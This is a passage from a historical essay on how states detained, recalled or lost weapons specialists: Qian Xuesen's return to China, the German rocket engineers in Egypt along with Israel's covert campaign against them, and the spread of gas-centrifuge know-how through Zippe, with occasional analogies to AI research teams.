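Foreigners did not normally need permission to leave the United States. The American negotiator U. Alexis Johnson explained in *Telegram 354 from Geneva* in 1955 that they just bought a boat ticket, so the government had to issue individual orders against those it wanted to keep. The Justice Department began issuing these orders in late 1950 as a temporary measure, after China entered the Korean War. From 1952 a Defense Department board chose people whose training might make their departure dangerous.

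Yafeng Xia's *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (2021) gives the number of restricted scientists and students as roughly 175. The State Department official Everett Drumright, in *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, counted 120 in May 1954. His figure covers only people still in the country then, so the two may be compatible. Meanwhile, the government was paying for other Chinese students to go home. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American student-exchange body, reported that about 1,300 had left and that the government had paid some or all of the fares of about 930.

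Drumright thought the board had restrained far too many people. He wrote that very few of the 120, if any, had the scientific stature to endanger American security by working in China. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) reports that a researcher named Huang and twenty-five other affected students had told President Eisenhower that they had never had access to classified information.

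In May 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, reported in *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* that a committee of several departments wanted a narrower test, under which the government would keep holding people only if their return would "substantially injure" American defence. In June another official, Walter McConaughy, reported in a document also titled *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* that the Defense Department had so far found only one person it could not release, Qian.

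McConaughy added that Qian no longer wanted to leave. A year later Qian wrote to a senior official in Beijing asking for help to return. He may have changed his mind, or he may have told American officials what he thought was safe to say. Wang Bingnan, China's negotiator, complained in 1955 that many Chinese in the United States did not apply to leave because they feared interrogation. A home state will have trouble finding out who wants to leave if it punishes people for wanting to.

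### The bargaining over prisoners

China was holding about 40 Americans, and the Justice and Defense departments soon refused to review the detained students' cases unless the State Department agreed to release the students only in exchange for Americans. Drumright called this condition dubious "morally and legally" and warned that the detentions made China's complaints about the United States more plausible.

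The prisoners who drew the most attention were eleven airmen whom China had shot down in 1952 and convicted of espionage in November 1954. According to a State Department history, China freed them on 31 July 1955, the day before the two countries' ambassadors began talks in Geneva. On 2 August, Wang asked the United States to lift its restrictions on Chinese nationals. Nagoski and Osborn's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* records that the next day the immigration service revoked its order against Qian, the last one still in force.

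Beijing apparently did not know that the order against Qian had ended. On 7 August the PRC Foreign Ministry (1955) told Wang to use Qian's letter as proof that restrictions remained. Wang raised the case the following day, and Johnson replied that Qian could go if he wished. The order had ended five days before Wang raised the case, although the letter is often credited with winning Qian's freedom.

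The Chinese instructions that Xia translated give a broader motive for freeing the airmen than a trade for Qian, which is how the release is often described. Beijing wanted to remove an American grievance, move on to talks between foreign ministers and eventually gain diplomatic recognition. China also let the airmen go first, and the two governments did not agree on the return of civilians until 10 September. Still, the dates suggest a connection, and Dulles's telegram shows that American officials had hoped since 1954 to free Americans by releasing Chinese.

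Qian sailed from Los Angeles that month on the *President Cleveland* and entered China through Hong Kong on 8 October. Many of the other former detainees did not follow. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted only 39 who left after the orders were lifted. The State Department's *Telegram 1294 from Geneva* records a complaint by Chinese negotiators that 38 of 103 had still not returned, which implies that 65 had. The counts conflict, perhaps because they cover different people and periods. Neither shows that detention persuaded anyone to stay, since McConaughy had reported in 1954 that only 57 of the 124 on one list seemed to want to go.

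### What China and the Soviet Union supplied

China quickly gave Qian a great deal of authority. In 1956 he wrote a plan for a missile and aviation industry and became the first director of the Fifth Academy, a new missile institute under the defence ministry. He also directed a new Institute of Mechanics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He taught an introductory course on rocketry to the Fifth Academy's recruits, while Zhuang Fenggan, another engineer from Caltech, taught them aerodynamics. In 1958 he helped establish a university to train more scientists.

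Under an agreement of October 1957, the Soviet Union supplied China with two R-2 missiles, the improved version of the V-2 that Korolev's team had built, along with technical data, tooling and specialists to help China manufacture them. Relations then broke down, and the Soviet Union recalled its advisers in the summer of 1960. That November China launched its own copy of the R-2, the Dongfeng-1.

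China's first missile was a Soviet design, just as the Soviet Union's first had been a German one. Qian was mainly a theorist. He could teach people how rockets worked and advise the government on what to attempt, but he had never run a factory that built large missiles. The Soviet specialists brought practical knowledge of the kind that MacKenzie and Spinardi found is hard to write down. They left less than three years after the agreement, and Chinese engineers finished the work without them.

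Chinese engineers developed the next missile, the Dongfeng-2, from the Soviet design. It failed on its first flight in March 1962 and succeeded in June 1964. In October 1966 China fired one with a live nuclear warhead from Gansu province to a target in the Xinjiang desert. The missile came from Qian's institute, but a separate programme built the bomb under physicists such as Qian Sanqiang, who had trained in France and was unrelated to Qian Xuesen. In April 1970 China put its first satellite into orbit on a rocket its engineers had developed from a longer-range missile.

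Other specialists did much of this work. Ren Xinmin, who led the development of rocket engines, had studied at the University of Michigan and returned in 1949, six years before Qian Xuesen. Qian Ji, one of the satellite's main designers, earned his degree in China. Qian Xuesen also made mistakes. He put himself in charge of a project for a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, which was far beyond what China could build. China cancelled it, and he did not manage another missile project.

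Qian's personal contribution is hard to determine. Dwayne Day notes in *A dragon in winter*, an article in the online magazine The Space Review, that Qian's biographer Iris Chang considered his part in the missile and space programmes the biggest gap in what was known about him. The official Chinese biographies, written by his secretaries, give no sources and serve a state campaign that presented him as a model patriotic scientist.

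American accounts exaggerate his importance too. *The China Cloud*, a book by two Americans published soon after the 1966 test and quoted by UnHerd, argued that China could not have built its bombs and rockets until the late 1970s without American help. This is very unlikely. Qian did not design the bomb, which China first tested in 1964, and the Soviet Union would probably have supplied the R-2 even if he had not returned. His most plausible contribution was to give Chinese leaders a credible plan early on and train people to carry it out, which may have saved several years.

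Carrigan's argument that nuclear states usually get foreign know-how from their own returning citizens fits China's missile programme well. China did not have to persuade Qian to adopt a new country. But his position was not completely secure. In January 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, a rival faction removed him and other leaders from the missile ministry, and he did not return for several months, until Premier Zhou Enlai intervened.

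### Did the delay work?

Defence officials hoped that Qian's knowledge would lose its value if they kept him away from secret research for long enough. Feedbagel's *America's Strategic Blunder* quotes the reasoning behind Eisenhower's approval of Qian's release, which was that any classified information he had in 1950 was "outdated by later research" and already well known in the Soviet bloc. The quotation is second-hand, but the idea was common. The Soviet Union kept its best-informed German engineers for up to five years for the same reason.

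The delay did protect some secrets, because Qian had no part in the classified American missile work of the early 1950s and so could not take it to China. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing wrongly claimed that he had worked on the Titan, an intercontinental missile, and had given its technology to China. FAS's *Tsien Hsue-Shen and the Secret*, citing Day, reports that the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left.

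China had no missile industry in 1955, so Qian's knowledge was still advanced there even where it was out of date in the United States. Chinese engineers began with a rocket descended from the V-2, whose designers Qian had questioned in 1945, and they did not need the latest American secrets to build it.

Qian also kept working. In 1952 he published a paper on the automatic navigation of long-range rockets, and in 1954 a textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics*, on keeping complicated machines stable and under control. Both subjects matter for guiding missiles. The United States had stopped him from learning secrets but left him free to do research that would help a missile programme.

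The delay in Qian's return also probably held China back by much less than five years. In 1950 China was about to enter the Korean War, and it did not start a missile programme until 1956. If Qian had returned in 1950, he could have trained engineers sooner, but they would have had no Soviet missiles to study and little money to build their own.

The policy hurt the United States, which lost Qian's help with its own missiles for five years and then lost him altogether. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the country, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian later refused an invitation to visit because he wanted an apology for his detention.

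A government that delayed an AI team's departure would face a similar problem. The delay might make the team's knowledge of particular unreleased models worthless to a rival at the frontier, but a host several years behind could still use the team's older methods and its experience running a large project.

### Suspicion and foreign talent today

People now cite Qian's case in arguments about how the United States should treat Chinese scientists. UnHerd argues from it that America is driving away talent that its rivals will use, and repeats the suggestion in *The China Cloud* that Qian might have stayed and become a leading figure in the American space programme. On this view, a government that treats foreign AI researchers as likely spies could push people who meant to stay into working for a competitor.

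The case for suspicion draws on recent espionage charges against Chinese students and professors, cited by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, in a policy brief on plans to revoke Chinese students' visas (FDD, 2025). The brief also notes that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. If that is right, a researcher loyal to an American employer could still come under pressure to pass on what they know, and checking their political views would not reveal the risk.

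Qian's history supports the first argument better, but only partly. He was settled in California, with a senior post and two American-born children, and he announced his resignation within weeks of losing his clearance. Yet about 1,300 Chinese students also left the United States, many with their fares paid, so family and patriotism evidently drew people back even when nobody had accused them of anything. Qian might eventually have gone too. A single case cannot show how many people suspicion drives away or how many secrets it protects. It does show that officials could do damage by acting on both fears at once, since they considered Qian too disloyal to employ but would not let him leave because he was so valuable.

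## German rocket engineers in Egypt and the responses of Israel and West Germany

In 1960 a group of West German rocket engineers began building ballistic missiles for Egypt, which was still formally at war with Israel. The group had only about twenty German members and never produced a usable weapon. Israel tried to stop it with threats, a kidnapping and letter bombs. West Germans argued for years over whether a democracy could order its citizens home. West Germany was the home state, Egypt the host state and Israel a third state.

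### Kamil's recruits and Sänger's institute

German officers and engineers had advised Egypt since 1950, before the revolution that brought Gamal Abdel Nasser to power. Rolf Engel, a rocket engineer and former SS officer, was one of the early arrivals. His company developed missiles a metre and a half long that were too weak to be useful, according to *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), which draws on Austrian, German and Swiss archives. The company closed in 1957, and Engel took a job in Italy.

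By then Nasser had stronger reasons to want rockets. After Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, he concluded that an arms programme, especially one that built rockets, could create a military balance with Israel. Making weapons at home would also free Egypt from foreign suppliers. *Die Straße der Störche* (Hagemann, 2023), a history of German and Austrian military experts in the region, notes that Egyptians blamed Britain for withholding modern arms in the 1948 war with Israel.

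In the summer of 1958, job advertisements appeared in German and Austrian newspapers. Hassan Sayed Kamil, an arms dealer, hired up to 600 specialists for Egypt through two companies. Leading staff earned more than 7,000 Swiss francs a month, with two months' leave a year and free transport for their families, furniture and cars. Most of these recruits built jet aircraft at Helwan, south of Cairo. The rocket team was much smaller, and claims that Egypt had 500 German rocket scientists mistakenly include the aircraft specialists.

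Most of the rocket engineers came from a research institute for jet propulsion in Stuttgart, which the space-flight theorist Eugen Sänger had founded in 1954. They had little work in West Germany, which had agreed not to build rockets with a range of more than 32 kilometres. The institute also had unclear responsibilities and too many funders. According to an extract in the news digest Daily Alert, Sänger and his colleague Wolfgang Pilz approached Egypt in 1959, rather than Egypt approaching them. These frustrations would fit that account.

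Sänger and Pilz began work in Cairo in 1960 with several younger researchers. A year later the West German transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the Stuttgart institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved in the work in Egypt. Sänger gave up his work in Cairo and later became a professor in West Berlin, but the threat led the others to move to Egypt permanently under Pilz. Heinz Krug, the institute's former business manager, set up a company in Munich called Intra to supply them with special sheet metal, valves and test equipment.

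Pilz had worked on engines at Peenemünde and then, from 1947 to 1958, for the French army's missile laboratory. The other senior members were Paul Goercke and Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist. Hagemann asks whether the engineers went for money, because they lacked careers at home, or because they still hated Jews, and notes that they knew their rockets could be used for either weather research or war. In a television interview reported by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Pilz insisted that his work was not directed against Israel "in any way" and compared it to West German foreign aid.

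### Factory 333

The rocket team worked at Factory 333, a military plant in Heliopolis, near Nasser's home on the edge of Cairo. Pilz later described the job as teaching. He wrote that Egyptian groups did the practical work under experienced Egyptian engineers, while the Germans checked it and helped where necessary. Brügge's *The missile development program in the UAR Egypt* traces the designs to the V-2, the Wasserfall (a German anti-aircraft missile) and early French rockets.

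In July 1962 Nasser announced four successful test launches, and the army paraded rockets through Cairo. He said they could reach any point south of Beirut, which included all of Israel. Riegler gives ranges of 280 kilometres for the smaller rocket, al-Zafir, and 560 for the larger, al-Kahir. FAS's *Egypt* gives 375 and 600, and mentions a third design meant to reach 1,000. These are design ranges, and Egypt never showed that it could hit a target at such distances.

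Pilz maintained that the demonstration had essentially completed the teaching contract. But in a March 1962 letter to the factory's director, which Israeli intelligence obtained, he had ordered parts for 900 rockets, more than a training course would need. The order included 2,700 gyroscopes (three per rocket), spinning devices that help a missile sense when it is turning off course.

The team never solved guidance. A simple ballistic missile can correct its course only while its engine burns, and after that it falls like a thrown stone. Its range grows roughly with the square of its speed when the engine cuts out, so a 1 per cent error in speed shifts the impact by about 2 per cent of the range. At al-Kahir's full range, that is about 11 kilometres, enough to miss a city. In 1965 the Austrian ambassador in Cairo learned that the rockets still had no guidance system, by far the hardest part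 to make.

This failure had two main causes. Pilz and most of his team came from a propulsion institute, and recruits bring knowledge of the parts they have worked on, as the British bomb programme had shown. Egypt also lacked a precision industry to make the components, so the team had to buy them abroad through suppliers such as Krug.

### Threats, letter bombs and the arrests in Basel

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, was watching Pilz before he moved to Egypt. One of its agents, Peter Malkin, broke into Pilz's laboratory in Cologne and photographed plans for liquid-fuel engines. The Mossad later sent the engineers threatening letters. When these failed, it turned to violence in a campaign known as Operation Damocles.

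Some accounts date the start of the violence to 7 July 1962, when a small plane crashed in north-west Germany, killing its pilot and Kamil's wife, Helene. Kamil had changed his plans at the last moment and was not on board. Witnesses told investigators that the plane was flying low and slowly and the pilot seemed to be trying to land. Nobody has established the cause, so the crash is weak evidence of an Israeli attack.

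Krug disappeared in Munich on 11 September 1962. Police found his car two days later, and an anonymous letter then claimed that his kidnappers had killed him. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* repeats a popular story that Otto Skorzeny, a former SS commando leader working for the Mossad, killed him. But the Israeli journalists whom Riegler cites date Skorzeny's recruitment to August 1963, almost a year after Krug disappeared, so at least part of the story is wrong.

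A JTA report from the time, *Interpol Reports Egypt Kidnaped German Rocket Expert in Munich*, blamed Egypt for Krug's disappearance and said he had agreed to work for an Israeli-Italian rocket company. It also listed Pilz as missing, though he went on working in Cairo for years. Israel is much more likely to have been responsible. The following spring, the Austrian embassy in Tel Aviv reported that people in Israel did not deny that the secret service, or Israelis acting with its knowledge, had attacked the German experts.

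On 27 November 1962, Pilz's secretary, Hannelore Wende, was badly injured when she opened a letter bomb posted in Hamburg. The next day a parcel bomb at Factory 333 killed five Egyptian workers and injured ten others. The Mossad sent some of its bombs through Wolfgang Lotz, a German-born Israeli who posed in Cairo as a horse breeder and veteran of Rommel's army and invited German engineers to his parties.

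In February 1963 a man approached Kleinwächter's car in Lörrach, near the Swiss border, asked him for information and fired a pistol through the window. The bullet lodged in Kleinwächter's scarf.

Israel meanwhile had an informant, Otto Joklik, an Austrian who claimed to be an expert in radiation. He had worked for Egypt for about four months in 1962 before he went to the Israeli embassy in Vienna that October. He told the Mossad about two secret projects. Ibis was meant to fill warheads with cobalt-60, a radioactive material that would contaminate the area they hit. Cleopatra was meant to build two atomic bombs with uranium enriched in German and Dutch centrifuges. If he was right, the rockets' poor accuracy would matter much less.

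Joklik was a poor witness. Austrian police could not establish that he had earned a doctorate, and he had earlier tried to sell an irradiation machine that existed only as a wooden model. Israeli experts doubted that either project could work, but the Mossad's director, Isser Harel, believed that Israel faced a mortal threat.

On 2 March 1963 Joklik and an Israeli, Joseph Ben-Gal, met Goercke's two adult children at a hotel in Basel, Switzerland. Ben-Gal told the daughter, Heidi, to travel to Egypt within three days and persuade her father to stop work by the end of the month. Otherwise, he said, nobody could guarantee her father's safety. Police were listening and arrested both men.

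Switzerland refused to extradite them to West Germany. In June a Basel court sentenced each man to two months in prison for coercion. The sentences were light partly because the court accepted that Ben-Gal sincerely believed his country was in danger.

### Harel's quarrel with Ben-Gurion

Harel responded to the arrests with a press campaign. He persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the scientists, partly as reporters and partly as spies, and their articles caused a panic. Stories about germ-filled shells and death rays circulated alongside accurate information. The foreign minister, Golda Meir, told parliament that West Germany could not remain idle while Germans again helped to destroy Jews. The Spectator's *Rumours of Rockets* (1963) complained that all this had produced little hard information.

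The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had other reasons for caution. West Germany was secretly supplying Israel with weapons and in 1960 had promised it a loan of 500 million dollars, and a public campaign against Germany put both at risk. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, had the Defence Ministry and the army reassess the threat. They found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction and called Joklik a crook. Harel resigned on 25 March 1963.

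Accounts differ on how much of the violence Ben-Gurion had approved. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he ordered the Mossad to stop the programme. *Raketen gegen Israel* (Elsässer, 1998), an article in a left-wing German weekly, reports that he disapproved of Harel's operations. Both accounts may be true, since he could have ordered the Mossad to stop the programme without specifying how. Ben-Gurion resigned that June, and the quarrel over the scientists probably contributed.

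### Bonn's refusal to legislate

In 1962 the West German government told its embassies that the engineers' research in Egypt appeared to be peaceful and that it had no legal means to stop citizens from signing private contracts abroad. By March 1963 it was openly uncomfortable, and Hans Globke, who ran the chancellor's office, told a meeting of ministries that the government did not want Germans developing weapons in areas such as the Middle East. He thought the constitution left little room for a law against such work, and suggested finding the scientists other jobs.

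Articles 11 and 12 of West Germany's constitution protect freedom of movement and the free choice of occupation, but they were a smaller legal obstacle than the government implied. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that Article 11 did not cover leaving the country, and that the state could refuse a passport to protect important national interests. In 1964 Peres publicly suggested restricting the scientists' passports. Such restrictions might have kept new recruits at home, but an engineer already in Cairo could have stayed as long as Egypt let him.

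Politicians argued over a recall law, but parliament did not pass one. The government's spokesman, Karl-Günther von Hase, said that any solution must respect constitutional rights and not single out a specific group, which was hard to achieve when the problem was one small group in one country. In December 1963 the new chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, said the matter was not important enough for major political action. According to Elsässer, Germany passed a comparable law only in 1990, after another scandal over rockets for an Arab state.

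Foreign policy seems to have mattered to the government at least as much as its legal concerns. Under the Hallstein Doctrine, West Germany claimed to represent all Germans and treated recognition of East Germany as an unfriendly act. Its Foreign Office feared that a recall law would drive the Arab states to recognise East Germany. Industry also lobbied against the law to protect its business with Arab customers.

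Officials also argued that the engineers' departure would help the Soviet Union. A Foreign Office paper of April 1963 predicted that if the Germans left, Nasser would replace them with experts from the Soviet bloc, strengthening Moscow's position in Egypt. Elsässer repeats a trade union newspaper's claim that in 1961 the West German military attaché in Cairo had told two scientists who wanted to leave to stay for this reason. The story is second-hand, but the Foreign Office paper shows that officials did think this way. A government that wants to call an AI team home could face the same argument, that a rival's engineers would take over the work.

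The rupture that the Foreign Office feared came anyway, after the secret arms deliveries to Israel became public in October 1964. Nasser invited the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, to Cairo early in 1965, and West Germany responded by establishing diplomatic relations with Israel. Ten of the thirteen Arab League states, including Egypt, then broke off relations with Bonn. Speier (1967), in *Crisis and Catharsis in the Middle East, 1965*, concludes that East German aid did not make up for the West German aid that Nasser lost.

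Job offers were the only measure that West Germany carried through. It expanded a rocket test site at Lampoldshausen, near Stuttgart, and joined a European programme to build a satellite launcher. These projects provided legal, well-paid rocket work, and the lack of such work had helped send the engineers to Egypt. The Junkers company in Munich also hired missile experts who did not want to renew their contracts in Egypt, as JTA's *German Aircraft Makers Say Scientists in Egypt Seek Return Home* reported.

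### American diplomacy

The United States tried to limit the weapons themselves. In August 1962 an American envoy offered Israel Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. Ben-Gurion replied that he would gladly have no missiles if Nasser agreed to limits and controls, according to a telegram published by Jewish Virtual Library. The following February the White House aide Robert Komer suggested that both leaders might accept unspoken limits. In the *Memorandum on Arms Control Initiative in the Near East* (1963), also published by Jewish Virtual Library, he noted that Ben-Gurion was complaining about Egyptian rockets and radiological warfare, while Nasser worried about Israel's biological weapons and nuclear reactor.

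President Kennedy ordered arms-limitation proposals on 26 March 1963, the day after Harel resigned. Talbot sent the secretary of state a plan, *Arms Limitation in the Near East*, that took account of a failed secret mission in 1956. Kennedy wrote to Nasser in May and appointed John McCloy as his emissary in June. Under President Johnson, Talbot again raised missiles with Nasser, in a meeting described in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Arab Republic*. Egypt kept its rocket programme throughout these talks.

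American officials did less about the specialists. One asked colleagues whether there was any way to discourage scientists, including Americans, from such work, according to a record held by the National Security Archive. When Prime Minister Levi Eshkol of Israel visited in 1964 and asked the United States to intervene with the West German government, the Americans told him his fears were exaggerated. They said he could count the real scientists on the fingers of one hand and that the rest were mechanics and fitters.

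### The Austrian aircraft specialists

Austria had a similar dispute with Israel over aircraft. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engineer, led the team that developed the engine for Egypt's planned supersonic fighter, the HA-300. He had been a Nazi party member, and the Soviet Union had held him after the war. He chose the team himself and said he had never asked about anyone's past.

Meir protested in 1964 after reports that some 350 Austrians held senior posts at Helwan. An Israeli memorandum of January 1965 listed only Brandner, about fifteen engineers and thirty-five technicians, and four other Austrians who worked on rockets. The smaller count is more credible because Israel had no reason to understate the problem, though the memorandum may have missed some skilled workers.

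Austria's foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, replied that Austrians had a constitutional right to work where they liked and that he planned no special law. He also said publicly that, as far as he knew, no Austrians were building rockets. Peres suggested threatening to take away the engineers' citizenship. Austria instead made citizenship harder to lose. Under a 1965 law, Austrians who entered a foreign state's service lost it only if they harmed important national interests.

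Kreisky was more candid in private. He told the cabinet that the Austrians did work in the arms industry, and joked that they would come home sooner if the tax laws let them bring back their money. When Brandner had to dismiss workers in 1965, he offered Kreisky the names of fifty who were returning, and Kreisky suggested to the vice-chancellor that Austria's nationalised industries might want some of them.

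By then, some Israelis had decided that Brandner's team was harmless. Abba Eban, soon to be foreign minister, thought it would be foolish to stop Nasser from wasting money on bad aircraft when he could buy good ones abroad for less. Israeli officials took the rockets more seriously, because even an inaccurate missile aimed at Tel Aviv could hit another Israeli city, such as Haifa.

### When the Germans left

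Riegler dates the first wave of departures to the spring of 1964, when about 100 German specialists left Cairo. Some accounts have the Germans leaving by the end of 1963, which is too early. Goercke was among the rocket engineers who followed Sänger home, while Pilz stayed. A JTA report on Goercke's departure quoted Germans in Cairo as saying that about 500 of them were still at work and that the rocket team was "virtually intact". The figure of 500 included people working on jets as well as rockets, and the engineers had an interest in making the departures sound trivial.

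JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* said that more than 120 newcomers had arrived since early December, more than replacing those whose contracts ended in late 1964. The flow reversed during 1965. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets* reported at least 80 returns in five months.

Pilz resigned that June and left Cairo secretly. His lawyer confirmed that this left no German in a senior post in the rocket programme (JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them*). The lawyer later said that 20 to 25 West Germans remained in the programme, working under American management (JTA's *German Rocket Experts Reported Supervised by Americans in Egypt*). In January 1966 the New Zealand Press Association's *Rocket Speed-Up In Egypt* also reported that a German-American had replaced Pilz.

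The evidence better supports 1967 as the year the cooperation ended. FAS states that the West German government ended it in 1966, but that government had no law that allowed this. At the end of June 1967, after Israel had defeated Egypt in the Six-Day War, the West German Foreign Office received a report that all foreign rocket experts would soon leave and that Egyptian engineers could not finish the work alone. Brandner's group stayed until Egypt dismissed it in May 1969.

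### Why they left

Fear had some effect. Joklik said he left Egypt partly because Krug's disappearance had frightened him, though he told several versions of his story. But the last known attack was in February 1963, more than a year before the main departures began. The violence also gave Pilz a reason to stay. He said on television that he had no plans to return because the West German authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety. New recruits also kept coming. JTA reported that about 60 aircraft technicians had gone to Egypt despite American efforts and attempts by German aircraft firms to dissuade them.

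The job offers fit the timing better, since they began to take effect when the German space projects had work to give. They also attracted the few senior people whom Egypt could least easily replace. The Germans still in Cairo denied that higher pay had drawn anyone away, but they could hardly have said otherwise while working for Nasser. Jewish Virtual Library quotes the journalist Ronen Bergman, who suggests that nearly all the scientists accepted German jobs, "perhaps in fear for their lives". The threats and the job offers may have reinforced each other, since a threatened engineer with a good post waiting at home had a safe way out.

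The offers also became more attractive because Egypt was running short of money. It fell behind on salaries and tried to stop some engineers from leaving. After quarrelling with Kamil over payment for supplies, it ended his contract, and he told the specialists to go home. Brandner blamed a lack of foreign currency when he halved his team in 1965. His team is a useful comparison with the rocket engineers because it had fewer openings at home and less to fear from the Mossad. It shrank as the money ran out but lasted four years longer than the senior rocket engineers.

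Egypt still had no working missile after several years with an experienced team. Riegler attributes the failure mainly to Egypt's weak industrial base, along with technical and staffing problems and cost overruns, and gives sabotage a smaller part. This explanation is persuasive because the aircraft programme faced far less violence and failed for similar reasons. In 1965 its engine did not fit the airframe, and Egyptian factories could not make ejector seats.

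The attacks and job offers therefore probably shortened a programme that was already failing. Egypt fired none of its rockets in the 1967 war. It obtained working ballistic missiles in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union supplied it with Scuds.

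## How gas centrifuge experts carried uranium enrichment from country to country

A few specialists in gas centrifuges had a much more lasting effect than the German rocket engineers, who left Egypt without a working missile. Centrifuges can be used to make bomb material, and from 1956 onwards these specialists and the people who learned from their work carried the method from the Soviet Union to the United States, from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from Germany to Iraq.

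Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a bomb. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, separating them from the lighter ones that contain uranium-235. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a cascade.

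In the 1940s the main alternative to the centrifuge was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers in enormous plants. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), an American contractor estimated in 1960 that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant would need hundreds or perhaps thousands. A state could therefore hide a centrifuge plant much more easily than a diffusion plant.

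The wartime American bomb project tried centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down. The physicist R. Scott Kemp recounts in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) that the United States gave up an early lead this way and later learned from its spies that the Soviet Union had made important advances.

### German specialists in the Soviet atomic project

In May 1945 a team from the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, arrived in Berlin to find atomic scientists, equipment and uranium. Several leading Soviet physicists came too, dressed as colonels. The Russian weapons scientist Pavel Oleynikov reports in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany when the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff.

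Some Germans volunteered, though few expected to stay long. Manfred von Ardenne, who had his own laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. He flew to Moscow on 21 May, supposedly to sign an agreement, and an interpreter at the airfield asked whether he had brought his children. Soldiers were already packing his laboratory. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, thought he could not compete with American physicists and would be more appreciated in the Soviet Union. Others went because they were hungry, or because they believed promises that the job would last only a year or two.

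Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on producing uranium metal, had little choice. Two of the physicists in uniform asked him to join them for a few days of discussions, but he later wrote that the stay lasted ten years.

That August, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, told von Ardenne to build a bomb. Von Ardenne feared that anyone who built one would never go home, so he suggested working on enrichment instead. Beria's committee agreed. Von Ardenne and Hertz each received an institute near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

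The German nuclear specialists contributed more than the German rocket engineers, partly because the Soviets gave them real factories to work on, though they did not design the bomb itself. Riehl's group organised the production of uranium metal for the first Soviet plutonium bomb, and the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour. When the first Soviet diffusion plant produced nothing in 1948, officials brought in Hertz and two German colleagues, one of whom helped find a treatment for its corrosion.

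German uranium may have mattered more than German scientists. The Soviet search team found about 300 tons of uranium compounds, including over 100 tons in barrels at a tannery. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, reportedly believed that the find saved a year. Oleynikov credits German resources of all kinds with saving up to five years, but his figure appears to rest on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed ten years. Kurchatov's estimate is more reliable because he knew how little uranium he had before.

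Max Steenbeck, a former director at the electrical company Siemens, was a prisoner in a camp in Poznań when he wrote to the NKVD about his scientific background. He went to Sukhumi and worked out the theory of the centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, came from a prisoner-of-war camp in the summer of 1946 and took charge of the experiments. Their group grew to between 60 and 100 Germans and Russians. In March 1948 Moscow gave the group until 1 April to show that a centrifuge could separate uranium, and it succeeded on 21 March.

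In 1950 Steenbeck wrote twice to Beria, proposing to use centrifuges for the final enrichment that the diffusion plant could not achieve. When they met, he asked for contracts that set an end date for his staff's work. Zippe signed his that November. The rocket engineers on Gorodomlya had no such date.

In 1952 the Soviet Union moved the centrifuge work to a factory in Leningrad, where Zippe spent two more years with Soviet engineers. Soviet authorities then held him for another two years in a transit camp in Kiev. The Germans still at Sukhumi lost access to secret work in the autumn of 1952, and the first of them went home in March 1955, after what the CIA called a "cooling off" period. In 1956 Zippe returned to Vienna and Steenbeck went to East Germany.

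### What Zippe remembered

The Soviet authorities did not let Zippe take any notes or reports with him when he left. "I had it in my head," he recalled in *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a New York Times article reprinted by Electricity Forum. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he found that Western researchers were far behind his old team. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, questioned him in Washington and in 1958 hired him to rebuild the Soviet centrifuge at the University of Virginia, which he did within two years.

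The cooling-off period, like Qian Xuesen's detention, failed because the receiving country was too far behind for the delay to matter. This time that country was the United States, which led the world in most nuclear technology but had neglected centrifuges.

What the Americans learned also depended on which former prisoner they talked to. The CIA had earlier interviewed Kaiblinger, apparently a machinist on Steenbeck's project. He could provide a diagram and staff names, but he had seen little progress and repeated a colleague's view that industry would never use the system. Zippe had directed the experiments and stayed until the machine worked. A host that hired the first available person from such a project could easily conclude that the work was worthless.

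Zippe's share of the credit is disputed. In 1991 a Soviet engineer named Sinjov complained that the German design had been impractical when it reached Leningrad, and that his team had made all the remaining improvements. He accused Zippe of borrowing them for a patent he filed after his release. According to Sinjov, the Soviet government didn't object because it wanted to hide how good its centrifuges were. Both men had reputations to protect, but both could be partly right, since Zippe worked in Leningrad while the design was changing. If so, he took home Soviet know-how as well as his own.

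American officials asked Zippe to join their secret programme and become a citizen. He resisted because the request reminded him too much of the Soviet Union, but by then the United States could continue without him. The Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how easily others might build a centrifuge plant. Starting from the Soviet design, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and ran a working cascade within 15 months. The transfer had depended on Zippe's memory, which became much less valuable once he had used it to build a machine that others could study.

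### An agreement to keep centrifuges secret

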